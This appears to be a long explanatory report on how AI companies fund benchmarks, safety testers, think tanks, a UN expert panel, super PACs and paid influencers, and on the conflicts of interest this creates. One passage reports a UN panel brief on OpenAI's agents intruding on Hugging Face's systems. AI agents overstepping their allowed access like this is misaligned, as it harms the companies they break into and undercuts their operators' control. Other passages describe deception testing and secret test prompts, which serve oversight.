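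Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's entries for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data, so OpenAI seems to have paid for some of the checking as well as sponsoring the benchmark. Epoch gives the size of most large donations but not what companies paid for their projects, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It says most of its money comes from grants and donations. It also invests part of its funds in a portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success regardless of who pays for a particular test.

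Epoch's later work shows that a company can pay for a test without getting the questions. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. When Epoch tested a Google DeepMind mathematics system in 2026, Epoch's staff typed in the problems and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), but it had no limit on computing, so the score is not directly comparable with most others.

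Epoch's newest benchmark, launched in July 2026, mostly avoids leaked answers by using questions that no mathematician has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch owns the benchmark and sells the programs that check answers to anyone. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer has the advantage of checking its model's attempts as often as it likes, but a correct answer would still be a real discovery.

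### Who pays for safety benchmarks and leaderboards

Companies also pay for safety tests, often jointly. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that year, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The four companies and several philanthropic donors provided the money for outside research, including work on better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. A separate nonprofit was to administer the grants, advised by a committee that included people from AI companies, so the companies as a group have a say in which dangers the fund studies.

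MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts about subjects such as violent crime, child exploitation and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret. The benchmark may measure these serious harms well, but a good grade is little evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist their control.

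LMArena, a public leaderboard, ranks chatbots by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by the University of California's investment office and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also holds shares in OpenAI. This tie is indirect, and an investor has no obvious way to change millions of votes. The choice to rank by user preference probably matters more, because people may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a safe one, and companies have to please users to climb the ranking.

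### Testers who charge and testers who don't

Specialist testers examine models for dangers that a standard benchmark would miss, often before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, generally charges the companies a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and any other grants or investments from companies it tests. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules address the most blatant conflicts, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different tester next time.

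METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, including philanthropic grants, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept gifts from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding, but METR now refuses all donations from employees of leading AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its research and would otherwise have to buy.

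Outside testers depend on AI companies less for money than for access to unreleased models and internal records, which they can't buy. METR's early tests relied on informal arrangements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR as saying that it had no formal commitments from companies to give it access. If a company withdraws access, METR can't do the work, even though no payment has stopped.

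In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that, until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. The companies could also remove confidential information from the report, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

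METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful scientist might leave out a weak claim anyway, but METR had a reason unrelated to accuracy to avoid the comparisons, which would especially help readers who want to know which company is the most careless.

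The report still improved on some earlier ones because the companies had no right to approve the final text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. Outside reviewers have also published findings critical of companies that gave them access, including in several of the 2026 reviews in METR's *Updates*.

Secrecy makes this dependence harder for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality rules cover its funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the models it sees. Companies would be unlikely to share an unreleased model with a tester that discussed it publicly. But if a company refused access or quietly withdrew, the public might never know that a report was missing.

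### Government testers and required audits

Government institutes run on public money, so they don't need a company's fees, but they often need its cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models that companies choose to share. In August 2024 its US counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that found them too uncomfortable could decline to renew them. OpenAI's gift to the British institute's Alignment Project gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with a company it examines, although the gift does not pay for tests of OpenAI's models.

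A new technical method may make companies more willing to open their systems to outside testers. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, ran a pilot of it with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Keeping the prompts secret also stops a company from preparing its model for the exact questions, as it could with a benchmark whose problems it owned.

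From January 2028, an Illinois law will go further by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. These companies will no longer be able to refuse an audit. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason as Apollo to worry about losing a customer.

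## Think tanks, policy papers and expert panels

Legislators rarely have time to read technical studies of AI, so many rely on expert panels and on think tanks, which research and recommend policy. AI companies fund think tanks and publish their own policy papers, and some of their employees sit on the expert panels.

### How a donation becomes a policy paper

A donor can give a think tank general support, which the think tank may spend on anything, or a project grant for particular work. A project grant gives the donor more say over the topic, but the resulting paper often names the sponsor. Readers may never learn about general support, but it can still give the donor influence, because managers who want it renewed have a reason to keep the donor in mind when they hire analysts and approve topics.

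A donor's share of a think tank's whole budget can understate how much one programme depends on that donor. Suppose an AI company gives $500,000 a year to a think tank that spends $10 million a year. The gift is 5% of the budget, but if it all goes to an AI programme costing $1 million, the company pays for half the programme, and the analysts could lose their jobs if the funding stopped.

Policy papers rarely go through peer review, but an analyst might send a draft to several experts, including someone at the company that funded the paper, since company staff often know the subject well. The company's reviewer might correct a mistake or press for a milder recommendation, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell which happened.

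The think tank then promotes the paper by holding a launch event, offering the author for interviews and sending the author to testify. The US House of Representatives asks outside witnesses to disclose related government grants and payments from foreign governments, but not donations from companies. A news story may quote "a fellow at" the think tank without mentioning the donor. The company can also cite the paper to officials as independent support.

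Industrial selection can also happen in policy research. A company that wants light regulation can fund a think tank that already favours it, so the analysts it funds can be sincere in what they write.

### New America and Google

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns New America, a think tank in Washington. The New York Times reported in August 2017 that Google, its then executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million since 1999. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's research on monopolies, published a statement praising European regulators for fining Google €2.4 billion. According to Lynn, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. Slaughter soon told Lynn that his team of about ten people had to leave.

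Google denied playing any part in the split. Slaughter attributed it to Lynn's refusal to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality, not to the content of his work. But the newspaper also had an earlier email in which Slaughter warned Lynn that he was endangering funding for his colleagues, at a time when New America hoped to expand its relationship with Google.

The email is better evidence than the order of events because it shows a manager worrying about a donor. A manager can worry without any threat from the donor, so Google's money could have mattered even if its denial is true. Lynn set up a separate institute and kept criticising Google, but New America no longer published his criticism.

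### What think tanks disclose about their donors

US charities can keep donors' names out of their public tax returns, so outsiders mostly depend on what think tanks and donors choose to publish. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026) examines the donors of three groups that give Anthropic feedback on how its Claude models handle elections. Lucas, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, was looking for left-wing money, but the same donations also show ties to AI companies.

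The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, names donors on its website. It received $976,000 in two grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor has a tie to Anthropic. In 2024 it received $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation, and two conservative foundations each gave more than $300,000 a year. Its president, Zach Graves, said that its work shapes funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around", and that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. A $1.7 million grant paid in one year would fit that limit only if the think tank's revenue were at least $17 million, so Packard may have spread the money over several years. The limit applies to the whole organisation's revenue, so it doesn't show who pays for its work on AI.

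The Collective Intelligence Project also advises Anthropic. Its donors include the Ford Foundation, which appears in the project's 2024 annual report, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. In 2024, Ford bought $5 million of Anthropic shares and Omidyar bought about 50,000 shares. These purchases matter more here than the left-leaning politics Lucas mainly attributes to the foundations, because the project advises a company in which two of its donors have invested. The project did not reply to Lucas, and nothing in the article suggests that either foundation tried to influence its advice.

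The Future of Free Speech, at Vanderbilt University, received small grants from two free-speech and free-market groups. It reported in 2024 that chatbots refused right-leaning prompts more often than left-leaning ones. In 2025 it found that they refused controversial prompts less often overall. The change may be due to new models the companies released in the meantime, rather than to the group softening its criticism after contact with Anthropic. Lucas reports no payment from Anthropic.

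None of the donations that Lucas lists came directly from an AI company, but some came from foundations with a stake in Anthropic. A search for only names such as OpenAI or Google would have missed these foundations. To judge these ties properly, readers would need the amount, date and purpose of each gift, and its share of the budget for AI work.

### OpenAI's policy paper

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, welfare programmes that could respond quickly to job losses and faster development of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It also raised the idea of changing the tax system and the length of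 the working day.

Some critics saw the paper as public relations. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) argued that OpenAI was presenting itself as a responsible steward while it faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) reported that others called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

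The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but a paper can improve a company's image and still contain good ideas. Some of these could cost OpenAI money, depending on how a government paid for the wealth fund. But OpenAI risks little by proposing a policy that no legislature is about to pass. Whether it lobbies for the expensive parts would be a better guide to its intentions than the paper's tone.

If the aim of this funding was to repair AI's image, it may not work. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the public's negative view of AI comes from decades of distrust of companies and governments, and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix it.

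### Fourteen grants for policy ideas

OpenAI asked for responses to the paper and offered to fund some of them. More than 400 people and organisations replied, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August, OpenAI chose 14 projects, which are listed in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

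| Recipient | Planned work |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | Scenarios for AI's effects on jobs, through a bipartisan commission |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | How Europe distributes the economic gains from AI |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | A "Right to AI" and wider ownership of productive assets |
| Abundance Institute | How US states can expand electricity supply for data centres |
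| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits that follow workers from job to job |
| Tax Foundation | How AI could change tax revenue, and the options for taxation |
| Windfall Trust | Working groups on AI and economic policy in several regions |
| Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada, Brazil | What research institutions need in order to benefit from AI |
| Hospital das Clínicas, University of São Paulo | A trial of AI for organising patients' records |
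| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and responses for AI that improves itself out of control |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Sharing information across borders about AI and biological risks |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Training national security staff in AI safety |
| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Simulating how households respond to government policies |
| Yonsei University, South Korea | Using AI to assess parliamentary oversight |

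Recipients get an average of about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits, but OpenAI did not publish the individual amounts. The projects last six months, and recipients will report their results in 2027. OpenAI says it wants independent groups to challenge its assumptions. It did not say who chose the recipients or whether it may see drafts before publication.

The recipients differ politically: the American Enterprise Institute is on the right and the Progressive Policy Institute is on the centre-left. Three of the security projects concern serious dangers from advanced AI, so OpenAI was not simply paying people to call AI harmless. The sums are small for a large think tank but could matter a good deal to a small one.

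The choice of topics is more favourable to OpenAI. The Abundance Institute will look for ways to supply the data centres that AI companies need, and a "Right to AI" could bring them more customers. None of the 14 summaries mentions companies' legal liability for harm caused by their chatbots, or chatbots' effects on children, though OpenAI has a separate grant programme for research on teenagers. A legislator who reads the 14 studies will still learn much more about how society should adapt to AI than about what its developers should owe people they harm.

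Anthropic launched a similar scheme, the Economic Futures Program, in June 2025. It offers grants for research on AI's effects on work and the economy and brings people together to discuss policy. Like OpenAI's paper, the program directs attention to the consequences of AI's success. This topic suits the company, but it is also easy to justify because those consequences could be enormous.

The studies funded by OpenAI's grants have not come out, so it is too early to say whether the grants changed anyone's conclusions. A recipient's agreement with OpenAI would not be enough to show that its grant had an effect. The Tax Foundation, for instance, plans to judge taxes on AI by their neutrality, simplicity and stability, standards it has long applied to other taxes. If it opposes a special tax on AI companies, its earlier work would explain that at least as well as the grant. A fair test would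 compare each recipient's 2027 report with its work from before April 2026 and with the work of applicants OpenAI turned down. OpenAI could publish its list of those applicants with their consent.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research for governments. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The members elected the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs.

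The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel in September 2026, after Ahmed reported in Byline Times on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's rules do not forbid conflicts, so the acknowledgment does not by itself mean that anyone broke them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose conflicts when they seek nomination and throughout their term.

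The allegation concerns the companies' funders, and some of these ties are easy to confirm. When Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025, its backers included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Coefficient Giving, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The panel has received money from the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy that bought Anthropic shares. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the other donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain.

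*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that LawZero's grant from the UK's Alignment Project is worth up to £697,756. OpenAI's share of this, in proportion to its gift to the fund, is roughly £140,000. The British government told the House of Lords that the project's advisory board, which includes Bengio, has no role in choosing grants. The government did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared.

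Two panel members have much more direct ties. Joelle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Google has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Officials disclosed both members' employers when they announced the panel. The General Assembly's rules exclude UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies.

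The UN could have chosen a stricter rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and suggested allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The panel could then have drawn on some of the companies' expertise without giving their staff a vote on the main committee. The European Union's scientific panel on AI excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one.

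Even the EU's rule might miss an expert whose think tank depends on an AI company's donations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers had invested so heavily in think tanks and universities that the European Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts of interest. That may be too pessimistic, since the Commission could ask candidates who funds their employers.

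### Disclosure to the UN and to the public

The UN's main defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed safeguards where necessary, including recusal (keeping a member out of work affected by a conflict). These protections are real, but the General Assembly did not require the UN to publish the declarations, and readers can't take into account interests they don't know about.

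The final rules require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which an earlier draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged. But they drop the draft's explicit reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. That may make it easier for a candidate to decide that an indirect tie, such as a donor's shares in Anthropic, doesn't count.

Other scientific bodies vary in how much they publish about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's member governments set its rules on conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed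 principles for the AI panel, so the General Assembly did not establish how the panel would set such rules.

Governments also gave the panel no new budget. The General Assembly told the UN to support it from existing resources and encouraged companies, foundations and states to contribute. It required the UN to make these contributions public. The panel has named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions in its preliminary report of July 2026. They said this was not evidence of capture.

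Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum, a co-author, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. It also discloses that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The Omidyar Network is also a donor to the panel, so the article is a small example of a grant recipient publishing criticism its donor might not welcome.

### What the panel concluded

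The panel's critics allege different kinds of bias towards AI companies. Tucker and colleagues objected in July that the panel emphasised catastrophic risk over the harms and inequalities that existing AI systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They also pointed out that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers, even though it had criticised developers for assessing their own products.

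The panel's first thematic brief, in September, concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical fault in its model. The panel's approach could help OpenAI, because people who blame the model may ask less about who deployed it and whether the company should pay.

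The panel did address the company's role. It wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discussed civil liability, while noting that causation could be hard to prove. The dispute is therefore largely about emphasis. The panel has also warned that a few countries and companies hold too much power over AI, a message large AI companies would be unlikely to fund.

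There is also no good evidence that donors changed the panel's views. Bengio was warning publicly about catastrophic risk in 2023, two years before LawZero launched and three before the panel first met. Donors who shared that concern could support LawZero without changing Bengio's mind. The UN then chose Bengio for the panel, so its selection of members probably explains more of the panel's emphasis than any payment does.

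## Campaign groups, advertising and paid influencers

Campaign groups openly try to win elections and arguments, whereas think tanks and expert panels are supposed to weigh evidence. A company that advertises under its own name is at least honest about who is paying. Paid advocacy is more troubling when it looks like independent opinion, because people may trust a coalition of parents or a mother's video about her daily routine much more than they would trust an AI company.

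Two networks of campaign groups dominated AI-related campaign spending in the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its best-known donor is Anthropic.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, so it must name its donors. It received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to federal filings described in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The blog post *The Influence Machine* gives a total of more than $140 million, but this includes commitments, which donors may not have paid yet.

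Most of this money comes from company owners. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. The investor Joe Lonsdale has also contributed. A smaller part comes from a company, the AI search business Perplexity.

By the time of Koltai's article, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, most of it to two other super PACs. Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans, each received $20 million. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democratic candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for both advertisements, neither of which mentioned AI.

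Super PACs on the other side also run advertisements that don't mention AI. Public First's groups ran them for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, each tailored to its target voters' views of Trump. Such advertisements may change who writes AI laws, but they can hardly change what viewers think about AI safety. The networks' work on public opinion about AI itself matters more for that.

### Build American AI

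Leading the Future has an arm, Build American AI, that runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. When Build American AI launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Federal filings showed that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, at most 5% of the planned spending. Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026) reported that the group later said it had $50 million in cash. It is not known whether any AI company has given it money directly.

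In February 2026 Build American AI announced that it had signed up 500,000 "grassroots advocates". It said they were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing to Congress, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google's and Meta's advertising records that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar per advocate.

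The people on the list appear to be real, and campaigns of every kind advertise for supporters. But giving an email address in response to an advertisement about beating China is weak evidence that someone wants light AI regulation. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", so some people may have thought they were asking for stricter rules. A legislator who hears only the total would not know any of this. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", though he has an obvious interest in belittling it.

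### Paid influencers

In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers. The marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about AI and China, according to *The Influence Machine*. The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who posted about family life. Build American AI supplied sample scripts, one of which ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

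The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. At first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. Some labelled these posts as advertisements without making clear who had paid. Later, the agencies asked for videos warning that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and security. Some creators accepted, but others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to make political videos.

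These videos directed viewers' worry toward Chinese AI and did not dispute research on AI safety. Tobacco companies similarly drew attention to causes of illness other than smoking. The comparison is limited, because plenty of people worry about Chinese AI without being paid to, and the worry may be justified. Hiding the sponsor is harder to defend, because viewers who knew that investors in American AI companies had funded the script could have discounted it.

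Philanthropies concerned about AI risk also pay online creators. The scripts and prices don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

A larger campaign came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to share links to articles about AI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticizes AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Reporter Philip Dowdell noticed that the links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the articles. Tags in many of the links named Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators when followers click or sign up.

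Dowdell identified at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked "AI doomers", people who expect AI to cause catastrophe. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. Some of the articles themselves also seem to have been paid for. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus".

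The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, but they rarely identify its clients. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. This suggests a connection but does not prove that the group paid for the campaigns. Several campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". OpenAI's president would be unlikely to want that, so Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims. Urban Legend declined to comment.

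### Anthropic and Public First Action

Public First Action is a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. In February 2026, Anthropic gave it $20 million to support public education about AI and promote safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wanted policies such as more openness from AI developers and limits on exporting advanced chips. It also opposed any federal law that would override state AI laws without putting stronger safeguards in their place.

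Anthropic wrote that these policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a fair point about the openness rules, but limits on chip exports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Reporters understood the gift as election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said that Anthropic would spend it to back candidates, as did the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence an election, a restriction that Anthropic's February announcement had not mentioned. The restriction may have been in the agreement from the start, but Anthropic did not publish it with either announcement.

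A restriction like this has less effect than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million of its own and wants to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend all its own money on elections, so the company's gift still makes the campaign spending possible.

Public First Action could have funded its three super PACs entirely with money from donors other than Anthropic. It said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By early November, federal filings showed that it had given $24.3 million to the super PACs: Public First for both parties, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

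It is hard to trace what Anthropic's own gifts paid for, because Public First Action does not have to publish a list of its donors or itemise its spending, and its 2026 tax return is not due until 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

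The side that wants more openness from AI companies is therefore less open about some of its own election money. Voters can find Brockman and Andreessen named as donors to Leading the Future, but when they look up Jobs and Democracy they will mostly find Public First Action, whose own donors are largely unknown apart from Anthropic, which announced its gifts itself. Transformer also criticised Public First Action for presenting its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion. The two sides are similar on issue advertising, since Build American AI does not have to name its donors either.

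Meta pays for its own super PACs, which concentrate on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on them. Because Meta funds them under its own name, this money is easier to trace than most of the other funding described here. By contrast, outsiders cannot tell whether Innovation Council Action's money comes from AI companies, their owners or somebody else.

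| Group | Known money | Source | Are the donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million in federal filings | Mostly owners of and investors in AI companies | Yes |
| Build American AI | $50 million in cash, by its own account | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025; otherwise unknown | No |
| Public First Action | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account | Anthropic, which had given $40 million by July; mostly unknown otherwise | No, unless they come forward |
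| Public First Action's three super PACs | $24.3 million from Public First Action, and $1 million from Amodei | Public First Action and individual donors | Partly, because Public First Action need not name its own donors |
| Meta's super PACs | $65 million planned | Meta | Yes |
| Innovation Council Action | Unknown | Unknown | No |

### The primaries and the Delaware companies

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis by Sledge (2026) for The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. As a New York state legislator, Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety.

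Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that, in February, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against Bores and Public First Action's Democratic arm had put in $450,000. By the end of the race, according to Stan, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, these figures are slightly higher than Sledge's total, but either total is extraordinary for one primary.

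Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. This was a victory for Leading the Future, which had shown other legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of advertising against them. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, an attempt to punish a supporter of regulation may have drawn more public attention to AI.

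Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis. Super PACs must report both their donors and whom they pay. But if a super PAC pays a new company with no public profile, and that company pays the consultants and advertising firms, the super PAC reports only the first payment, so outsiders can't see who ended up with the money. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

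### The November results

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have chosen safe seats because the winners will vote on AI laws whether or not they needed its help.

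Cryptocurrency companies had already used this approach of backing likely winners, which makes a super PAC's success rate look better than it is. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

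AI super PACs did poorly in competitive races. The one they spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the election, according to Stan.

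*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the following morning. This widely quoted count makes the defeat look more like a rejection of AI than it was, because it combines the two industries' groups, and cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million.

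Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans in close races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, so a general swing against Republicans explains much of the pattern. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. Those votes are better evidence of how people felt about the industry, because people were voting on AI's infrastructure and not choosing between parties.

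Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money did not buy popularity, but its effect on legislators is harder to judge from election results, because those results don't show when a member of Congress drops an AI bill to avoid what happened to Bores.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The clearest case of an AI company hiding behind a group that looks independent concerns children. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival California ballot proposals.

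On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's full support. The Act would require companies to identify users under 18, stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them and submit to independent safety audits. California's attorney general would enforce it. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

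The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard later reported that OpenAI was its only funder. In February the campaign began emailing child-safety groups for support. The emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and did not mention OpenAI, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN that recounts the Standard's story.

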